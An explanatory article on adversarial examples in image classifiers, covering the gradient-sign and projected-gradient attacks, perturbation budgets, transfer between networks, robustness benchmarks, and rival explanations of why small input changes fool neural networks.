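# How small input changes fool neural networks, and what the public makes of it

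## How a small change to an input fools a neural network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a program correctly labels a photo of a panda. A researcher then changes each colour value by an amount too small to notice, and the program labels the new picture a gibbon. Researchers call this kind of change a *perturbation*. It alters the numbers the model receives without changing what the input means to a person. Researchers have since produced similar failures with sound recordings and solid objects.

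Opponents of this kind existed before modern neural networks. By 2004 spammers were adding innocent words to their emails to get past filters, and for years afterwards many researchers hoped that more complicated models would be harder to trick. Battista Biggio and colleagues had already undermined that hope when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that the networks then taking over image recognition were also very easy to trick.

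### Scores, loss and gradient

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cat, frog and truck, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale each number to run from 0 to 1. A *classifier* is a function that takes such a list and returns one score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score:

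$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

A standard last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these as probabilities and call the largest one the model's confidence.

A neural network is a classifier built from layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the network's parameters, written θ, a large set of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. For a training picture $x$ with correct label $y$, a *loss* $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how bad the output is. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if it is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

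The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if one number increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. In training, the software repeatedly computes the slopes for the parameters and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can use the same software to compute slopes for the input instead, leaving the parameters unchanged. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 slopes, one per colour value, and the sign of each slope gives the direction in which to nudge that value to raise the loss. The calculation takes little computation (a single backward pass through the network), and anyone who can train a network can do it.

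### The discovery in 2013

Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect as one of two odd properties of deep networks. The other, which concerned what individual units inside a network represent, attracted much less attention.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. The search used a general-purpose optimisation routine, which was slow but reliable. The paper's examples include ordinary photographs beside near-copies that the network labelled "ostrich".

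*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from two observations that suggest the weakness is not limited to one badly trained network. Other networks, with a different design or different training pictures, often mislabelled the same altered image. Softmax regression, a model so simple that it has no hidden layers, also had the weakness.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes fool deep networks because the networks are too linear. This was nearly the opposite of the guesses made at the time, which blamed the networks' complexity. Under that explanation, a highly nonlinear function can change sharply between one point and the next, so the space of pictures might contain countless tiny pockets of error that ordinary test pictures never land in.

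### How large a change counts as small

Their argument requires a way to measure the size of a change. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest change that a test allows the attacker to make. Comparing a perturbation with ε requires combining thousands of separate changes into one number. Mathematicians have several ways of doing this, called norms.

The L∞ norm (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, the common choice for CIFAR-10, each colour value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, and all 3,072 values may move at once. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74, and turning one black pixel white while leaving the rest of the picture alone gives about the same length. An L2 budget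 of 1.74 therefore permits both perturbations, while an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits only the faint change across the whole picture.

Choosing ε means judging how much a picture can change before people stop recognising it. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection. They argued that each pixel there amounts to "ink" or "no ink", and that people could still read the digits without difficulty. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, on which a classifier's failure is uninformative. They also treat the norm as a stand-in for similarity as people see it, and call for better measures.

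### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with how images are stored. An ordinary image file rounds each value to one of 256 levels, so any detail finer than 1/255 of the range is lost before a classifier receives the image. A classifier should therefore give the same answer to two inputs that differ at every pixel by less than that amount, but even a very simple one can give different answers.

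Take a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Its score for an input $x$ is $w^\top x$. After a perturbation η the score is

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

Under an L∞ budget, the score rises most when every input moves by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. This perturbation is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, it raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though the budget stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", a hidden message that happens to match the model's weights and so outweighs much stronger signals in the picture.

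Some numbers make this concrete. Let the model have 3,072 inputs, as for a CIFAR-10 picture, let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let the budget be 8/255, or about 0.031. A change to one input shifts the score by roughly 0.0003, which hardly matters. If all 3,072 changes line up with the weights, the shift is

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

Now keep every change at the same size but let a coin toss decide whether it goes up or down. About half of the pushes cancel the other half. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift is whatever imbalance the coin tosses leave over. For independent pushes the variances add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of their number:

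$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

Dividing the aligned shift by the random one gives

$$\frac{\epsilon m n}{\epsilon m \sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n} = \sqrt{3072} \approx 55.$$

The budget and the weights cancel, so the ratio depends only on the number of inputs. For a larger picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, it is about 388. The aligned and random perturbations are the same size in both L∞ and L2. They differ only in their pattern of plus and minus signs, and a person looking at the picture cannot tell which pattern is the harmful one.

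Suppose the model answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero, and a picture scores 0.5. The aligned perturbation lowers the score to about −0.46, so the answer changes. Slightly more than 4 brightness steps per value would have been enough. The random perturbation leaves the score within a few hundredths of 0.5. For random signs to produce a typical shift of 0.5, each value would have to move by about 90% of its range, which would make the picture unrecognizable.

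*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) established the same square root as in this toy example for linear classifiers in general, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to those with curved boundaries. Let $r^*$ be the shortest perturbation, measured in L2, that changes the label of a given input with $d$ numbers. If the boundary between the classes does not bend too sharply, a perturbation in a random direction must, with high probability, be on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as $r^*$ to change the label. Fawzi and colleagues checked their estimates on trained deep networks and found them very accurate.

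They also considered an attacker who can search for the worst perturbation only among combinations of $m$ randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times $r^*$. If $m$ is one hundredth of $d$, that is ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to see in a complex picture. So an attacker does not have to find the single worst direction.

### From the gradient to an attack

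A deep network is not a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it comes close enough, because its designers wanted it to: the popular building blocks behave linearly over much of their range, and this makes networks easier to train. If the loss is nearly linear in the neighbourhood of a picture, the gradient plays the part that the weights played above, and the most damaging perturbation within an L∞ budget follows at once. They called the result the fast gradient sign method:

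$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each is positive or negative. Every input value moves up or down by the full budget in a single step. Values that leave the valid range then have to be clipped back into it (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). To push the network toward a chosen label $t$, the attacker uses the loss for that label and subtracts the step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes this as $x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$.

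This one-step method produced the panda image that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of its day, classified as a gibbon. The maximum change to each pixel value, ε, was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. On the full MNIST test set, with ε at 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network (a type of deep network) to 89.4%. The maxout network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, with ε at 0.1 on rescaled images, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images, also with very high confidence.

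Their clearest demonstration used logistic regression, a linear model, to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. The one-step method is exact for this model, meaning that no other perturbation within the L∞ limit increases the model's loss more. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation was the pattern of signs of the model's weights, and to a human reader it looked like neither a 3 nor a 7.

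For deep networks one step is only an approximation, since the slopes change as the picture moves. The obvious remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This is *projected gradient descent*, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard of comparison:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, α is the length of one step, and Π is the projection in the method's name. Under an L∞ budget, the projection moves any value that is more than ε from the original back to the limit. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. In their main CIFAR-10 runs, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 brightness levels within a budget of 8.

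This kind of search can stop at a local maximum of the loss even when a much higher one exists within the allowed change. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The endpoints were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. From these results, they conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not find points with much higher loss than projected gradient descent does. They acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

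Repeating the attack step lowers a network's accuracy further. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by training it on perturbed pictures, a method called adversarial training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% with seven steps, and 45.8% with twenty.

### How far linearity explains it

That last comparison is also a problem for the linear explanation. If a network were linear within the budget, one step would be the best possible attack and repeating it would not help. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) raise this point in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and take it as a sign that the local curvature of networks matters too.

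Tanay and Griffin (2016) raise a different objection in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argue that linear behaviour is not enough to produce adversarial examples even in linear models, because the boundary between the classes must also lie close to the data, at a tilt. In the toy model above, an aligned shift of 0.96 overturns a score of 0.5 but would not overturn a score of 5. The formula $\epsilon m n$ gives the size of the shift, but it doesn't explain why ordinary pictures lie close enough to the boundary for a shift of that size to change their classification.

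Still, the linear explanation did better than its early rivals when Goodfellow and colleagues tested them. One was that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out if many networks were averaged. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starts and combined their votes, but the group still had an error rate of 91.1% on perturbations aimed at all twelve together. Another was that a model would resist perturbations if it also had to capture what real digits look like. The one they tested had an error rate of 0.88% on clean digits and 97.5% on perturbed ones.

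A radial basis function (RBF) network, a model with little linearity whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point, behaved differently. It got 55.4% of the perturbed digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits, as the linear view predicts. However, the model was weak to begin with, and deeper versions that resisted perturbations could not fit even their training data well. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models that are easy to train are easy to perturb. This fits what they measured, but it is probably too strong as a law, given the two objections above.

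### Why one picture fools several networks

The linear view is most convincing as an explanation of *transfer*, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool others. On this view, a perturbation only needs to point broadly along the gradient and be long enough, and networks trained for the same task have similar gradients because they have learned similar weights. If errors instead sat in tiny scattered pockets, it would be a strange coincidence for two separately trained networks to have a pocket in the same place. Goodfellow and colleagues traced a network's scores along the gradient-sign direction and found the wrong answers in one long unbroken stretch.

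Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the wrong answers that different models gave. They made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and passed them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both erred, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The softmax classifier, which is more linear than the RBF network, agreed with the maxout network far more often, as their explanation requires, though they acknowledge that the explanation does not account for every shared mistake.

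Transfer matters in practice because someone who cannot inspect a company's network can train a substitute, attack that, and try the resulting pictures on the original. This works less well than attacking the original directly. The hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean pictures correctly. Under a seven-step attack, its accuracy fell to 50.0% when they made the pictures using the network itself, and to 64.2% when they used an independently trained copy. Pictures made using an ordinary, unhardened copy only reduced it to 86.0%.

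### Deliberate change, accidental change, and two kinds of accuracy

The same network can have an accuracy of 86% or 46% depending on who is attacking it and how. Researchers therefore attach a *threat model* to every robustness figure. The threat model states what they assume an attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. In most of the tests above, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters, may change each value by up to ε, and succeeds with any wrong label. An attack with this full knowledge is called "white-box". A "black-box" attacker has no access to the parameters and must work with a substitute or with the network's answers. A targeted attacker needs one particular wrong label, which is harder to get.

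*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it gets right under every allowed perturbation, so a single wrong answer makes that picture count as a failure. With 8 brightness levels of leeway in each direction, a CIFAR-10 picture can have up to $17^{3072}$ variants, a number with almost 3,800 digits, so nobody can check them all. Evaluators instead run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that the model still gets right. Salvatore and colleagues stress that the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may find a perturbation that these attacks missed.

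A network's accuracy on clean images gives some indication of how it will handle accidental changes, but very little of how it will handle an attack. Faint noise from a camera sensor raises or lowers pixel values at random, so its effects mostly cancel, as in the coin-toss case. A network can classify practically every picture correctly despite such noise, even if each picture also has a direction in which a small change would fool the network. Training on noisy images does not remove those directions. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits after randomly adding or subtracting ε at each pixel, and the one-step attack still produced an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% without such training.

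Networks can still fail when there is no attacker. Fog, an unusual camera angle or a worn sign can change an image by far more than 8/255, and in a pattern that is far from random. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. *Brittleness* is the broader term for a model's tendency to fail after changes that would not trouble a person, whether or not someone designed them. To assess the risk of accidental failures, researchers need to know how often the model fails on changes that actually occur, while for attacks they need to know whether any change available to an attacker would make it fail.

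A network can label most ordinary pictures correctly and still have a robust accuracy of zero. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, lists such a network in its last row (as of April 2026). The network has a common design, WideResNet-28-10, and was trained on CIFAR-10 in the standard way with no defence. Its clean accuracy is 94.78%, but its robust accuracy under an L∞ budget of 8/255 is 0.0%. For essentially every test picture that the network labels correctly, the attacks have found a version, at most 8 brightness levels away at any point, that it labels wrongly. The network at the top of the list has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, though scores above zero could still fall if somebody invents a stronger attack. Salvatore and colleagues found in March 2026 that researchers still had no consensus on why such pictures exist.

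## The view that networks have not learned human concepts

One explanation is that a network trained to recognise cats has not learned what people mean by "cat". During training it only has to separate photographs of cats from photographs of other things, and many rules will do that. The rule it learns may also accept an enormous number of pictures in which nobody would see a cat. On this view, when an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so that the network labels it "gibbon", the altered picture fits the network's category of gibbon but not the human one.

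### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

The best early evidence for this view came from images that people couldn't recognize as anything. Szegedy and colleagues had made slight changes to photographs, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated their images from scratch in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their program repeatedly mutated images, keeping those that a network scored most confidently for each category. In one version, every pixel varied independently, and the results looked like television static. In the other, a pattern generator drew the whole image, so the results had symmetry and repeated shapes.

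Both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations on a network trained on MNIST digits, with pictures that looked nothing like digits. Nguyen and colleagues then turned to AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The static images did worse there, with a median confidence of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although they reached at least 99% for 45 categories. The patterned images had a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as the network's confidence in real photographs.

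The researchers had hoped for recognisable pictures, and the generator could draw them. Visitors to a website had used it to breed images by picking the ones they liked, and the network often gave those images a label related to the human one. Images bred only to raise the network's score instead collected a few distinctive features of the object. The "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many pictures repeated one feature, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence a little. The researchers inferred that such networks learn parts and textures better than the overall structure of objects, an idea close to what others call shortcut learning.

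Their leading explanation was that AlexNet is a *discriminative* model. It estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given a picture, by dividing the space of pictures into regions. A region can extend far beyond the training photographs inside it, and a picture deep within it gets a confident label however odd it looks. A *generative* model would also estimate $p(x)$, how likely the picture itself is, so its users could discount confident labels on very unlikely pictures. No generative model of the time could handle ImageNet, so they could not test this.

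Retraining with the fooling images as an extra category cut the median confidence for newly bred patterns on ImageNet from 88.1% to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference on MNIST. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments on later networks. With the original settings, the median confidence for static was 25.89% on AlexNet but 95.08% on ViT-B/16, an image classifier built on the transformer design that language models also use. Their own method, which changes less than 4% of a black picture, reached a median confidence of at least 96% on all three networks they tried. It still worked after retraining when they allowed it three times as many attempts.

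But fooling images are weaker evidence for this view than they seem, because these classifiers must distribute their probability over the categories they were trained on, with no option for "none of these". Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that training teaches such models to tell classes of object apart, but not necessarily to tell objects from arbitrary non-objects. A person who had to assign an image of static to one of 1,000 categories would also pick one, though presumably not with 99% confidence.

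### The size of a category

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how far a network's "cat" region extends. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a category as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that category with confidence above a chosen level. Despite its name, this set may not be a manifold in the mathematician's sense of a smooth surface.

Nobody can list the set, so they sampled it. Each sample starts as static, with every colour value drawn at random between 0 and 1. A gradient search then changes the picture to raise the network's confidence in, say, "cat", and stops once the confidence passes the threshold. They collected up to a million such pictures and asked in how many directions the pictures vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

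$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The λs are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which measure the variance along a set of perpendicular directions. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is exactly $k$. Adding very faint variation in another direction hardly changes it. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) describe the ratio as a soft count of the directions that matter, and note that the same number of highest-variance directions typically accounts for 70–80% of the total variance.

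The participation ratio for a standard CIFAR-10 network was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. On ImageNet, the ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this *exponential misalignment*, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If each direction allowed only two distinguishable positions, 20 directions would give about a million pictures, and 3,060 directions would give a number with more than 900 digits.

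The same pattern appeared in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Its sets had roughly 135,000 dimensions. Samples for "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, and so did samples for a control prompt of random letters beginning "kjdbfkw". The control confirms that CLIP gives high scores to pictures without any content. But if even a meaningless string has such a set, the set for bedrooms is little evidence of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms in particular.

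### Why so large a region would lie close to every picture

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples arise because the set of images a network confidently labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction in the space of possible images. They reason that this leaves few directions in which a photograph of a dog can be far from the set, so a small change to any dog photograph can make the network confidently label it "cat". Similarly, a random point in a room is usually nearer to a sheet hung across the room than to a single wire.

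They work out the distance for a toy region, a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions placed at random in a picture space with $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture $x_0$ to this ellipsoid $\mathcal{E}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}(x_0, \mathcal{E})^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right\}\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term is the gap in the directions where the ellipsoid has no extent at all. The second is the remaining gap in the directions where it has some extent but doesn't reach far enough.

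If $D = 3072$ and the ellipsoid is long enough for the second term to vanish, the squared distance is about 509 with 20 dimensions and 2 with 3,060 dimensions. The distances themselves are 22.6 and 1.4. A perturbation that changes every colour value by the full 8/255 has a length of 1.74, so it could cover the second distance but is much too short to cover the first.

The second term deserves more attention than it gets in the argument, because dimension alone doesn't determine how near a region is. If $R$ is close to zero, the formula gives a squared distance of 512 whatever $d$ is. If the ellipsoid has 3,060 dimensions and the same spread as random static, the squared distance is about 46, a length of 6.8, which is almost four times the length of that perturbation. Most of this distance comes from assuming that the ellipsoid's centre is a random picture. With the centre at mid-grey, the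 squared distance would be about 1. The distances that Salvatore and colleagues measured on real networks therefore matter more than the toy model.

### The comparison across 18 networks

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions should lie further from any given picture. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and both held. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, down to about 250 for the most robust networks. The squared distance from random static to the region was about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most. Distances from photographs were similar but slightly shorter, and a smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

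A network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and all its samples still looked like noise. In a more robust network, with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, some samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer. These came from regions with ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) describe an earlier finding that changing a picture to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a category makes the picture resemble that category, whereas doing the same with a standard network usually produces a grainy version of the original. They found the same resemblance with networks made robust by another method, randomized smoothing. This suggests that the effect is a property of robust networks in general, not of one training method.

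The match with people is still poor. By this measure, even the most robust networks have about 25 times as many dimensions as photographs. Their samples also vary mostly in the wrong directions, overlapping only slightly more than chance with the main directions in which photographs vary.

### What the dimension figures measure

The figure of 3,060 may say more about the starting static than about the network. Chun and colleagues show that, for large samples under mild assumptions, the measured ratio follows

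$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma},$$

where $P$ is the number of samples, $Q$ is the number of values in each and γ is the true dimension. For pure static the last term vanishes. A million samples of pure static would therefore measure about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size, with no network involved. Those are very nearly the figures for the standard networks.

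This does not refute the hypothesis. If the search barely has to alter static to get a confident "cat", then confident "cats" do lie close to a vast number of pictures. But dimension and distance are not two independent confirmations, because the search procedure itself creates some of the correlation between them. A short search leaves the static almost intact, which keeps the dimension high. During a long search, the network's gradients impose a pattern on the static, and the dimension falls.

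The samples also don't represent the whole region. Photographs that the network confidently labels as cats are also in its "cat" region, yet for a standard network the search returns only noise. If every search began from the same grey square, the basic procedure would return the same picture each time, and the measured dimension would be zero.

A different method suggests that the regions are nevertheless very large. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, started from training photographs of other categories and searched only within random flat slices of picture space. Two flat sets generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space, as a line and a plane do in a room. The dimension of the "cat" region can therefore be worked out from the smallest slice that reliably contains a picture the network confidently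 labels "cat". For CIFAR-10, every category's region had a dimension above 3,000, whichever starting pictures were used.

The human side of the comparison is less certain, because photographs are only some of the images people would call a cat. People would still call a cat photograph with faint static a cat, so strictly speaking the human set also extends in all 3,072 directions. Such faint variation barely changes the participation ratio. Even static with as much variance as the photographs would raise a ratio of 10 only to about 40, which is still far below 3,060 but considerably closer to the ratios of the most robust networks.

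Salvatore and colleagues also estimated dimension from how far each sample lies from its two nearest neighbours. This method needs exponentially more samples as the dimension grows, and its estimates were still rising at a million samples, so the researchers treat them as lower bounds. The bound of about 150 for the most robust networks still puts their dimension above that of photographs, which is about 24. Lower bounds cannot strictly rank one network against another, since the network with the smaller bound could have the larger true dimension. But the order stayed the same at every sample size they tried, which makes a reversal less likely.

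### Whether high dimension causes the weakness

Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness is impossible unless the dimensions of machine and human categories match. The results from the 18 networks cannot establish this, because nobody had trained the networks to have fewer dimensions. The results show only a correlation, and robustness could be what reduces the number of dimensions. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes, a resistant network needs a longer search, and a longer search yields fewer dimensions.

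Another complication is that the ImageNet tests used the same 80% confidence threshold for standard and robust networks. Standard networks often give 85% or more to photographs they label correctly, while robust ones give only 60–70%. The threshold is therefore stricter for robust networks, and some of the shrinkage may come from their lower confidence in everything.

The earlier measurements are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Fort and colleagues, who include two of the 2026 work's three authors, found that networks with *higher*-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and image corruptions. They also trained a network on scrambled labels, which could not have taught it any human category, and its regions had fewer dimensions than those of a network trained on the true labels. They did not test attacks, and they measured dimension differently, so their results don't flatly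 contradict the hypothesis. But the results do make it hard to treat a high dimension as a direct sign that a network has missed the human concept.

A decisive experiment would reduce the dimension directly and then attack the network. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) came closest in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, where they trained classifiers to have gradients that align with human perception. The resulting networks were significantly more robust, and better alignment brought more robustness. This intervention supports the broader idea that a closer match with people makes networks harder to fool. But it changed the gradients, not the dimension, so the geometric version of the idea remains untested.

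The reverse inference, that a robust network has learned human concepts, has held up poorly. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the pictures matched individual choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, but their average had to be 50% because whenever one network in a pair agreed with a person, the other did not. A fairer test used 17 robust networks that had played no part in making the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

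## The view that fragility comes from the data and the geometry of images

A network can also learn correctly from its data and still be fragile. One explanation is that photographs contain faint patterns that do indicate the category, and training rewards the network for relying on them. Another is that pictures consist of so many numbers that nearly every picture is close to one the network gets wrong, whatever it has learned.

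### Features that predict the label and flip easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the case for the first account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Take two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and rescale $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

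$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is *robustly* useful if some agreement remains after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation δ from the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful *non-robust feature* helps a network classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong label. Ordinary training uses any useful feature, robust or not, because the usual loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

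### A network trained on mislabelled pictures

To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set from which a network could learn something true about the categories only through non-robust features. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a target label and used projected gradient descent to find a perturbation that made this network give that label. They limited the perturbation to an L2 length of 0.5, about 2.3 brightness steps per colour value if every value changes equally. They then stored the altered picture under the target label.

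To a person, the result looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "ship". Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network only on these photographs, then tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

They made two versions of the collection. In one, the target labels were random, so the visible content of a picture was almost unrelated to its label. In the other, each category received the label of the next category in the list, so the visible content predicted the label, but a network that learned this rule would get ordinary test pictures wrong.

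| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, label of the next category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The 43.7% result is better evidence than the 63.3% because the network that scored it could have learned an easy but misleading visible rule, yet still learned a good deal from the perturbations. The ImageNet figures are harder to compare with guessing because they come from nine groups of very unequal size, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 original categories.

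The perturbations therefore contained real information about the categories. The changes that led the first network to classify a picture of a dog as a ship also helped the second network recognise actual ships.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a training set with most of the non-robust features removed. To make each example, they altered a random training picture until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to a second picture. They then gave the altered picture the second picture's label. A network trained on these examples in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 85.4%, and a robust accuracy of 48.2% under an L2 budget of 0.25 and 21.9% under 0.5. A network trained on the original pictures had robust accuracies of 4.5% and 0% under the same budgets. Changing only the data produced some robustness, although adversarial training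 produced much more (82.5% and 70.9%).

On this account, adversarial examples also transfer between networks because networks trained on similar photographs pick up similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the second mislabelled collection. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Objections and later tests

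In a 2019 discussion of this work in the online journal *Distill*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. These examples did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify normal pictures. In their response, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are simply bugs, but argued that networks will stay vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and nothing in training discourages their use.

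Gabriel Goh argued that, in the randomly labelled collection, pushing a picture towards "ship" might add a trace of the robust features of ships, which the new network could learn from. Goh found that this leak could produce a small amount of test accuracy. It is a poor explanation for the 43.7%, because the robust features in the collection that gave that result point to the wrong label.

Goh also found a gap in the definitions. If you add a robust, useful feature to one that is easily changed but useless, the sum predicts the label but is easy for an attacker to flip. It therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though its fragile part contains no information about the label. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow this but reply that their experiments rule it out, since a network could not have learned to classify real photographs from changes to a useless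 part.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns in the data set that mean nothing to a person.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that these features are less useful in general than natural image features. If they were equally useful, a network should be able to learn good representations of pictures from them alone. That conclusion limits what "useful" can mean, but it does not contradict the accuracies in the table, which only require the features to help with labelling.

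*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the samples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Given Nakkiran's examples and the relabelling results, a mixture of the two seems most likely.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

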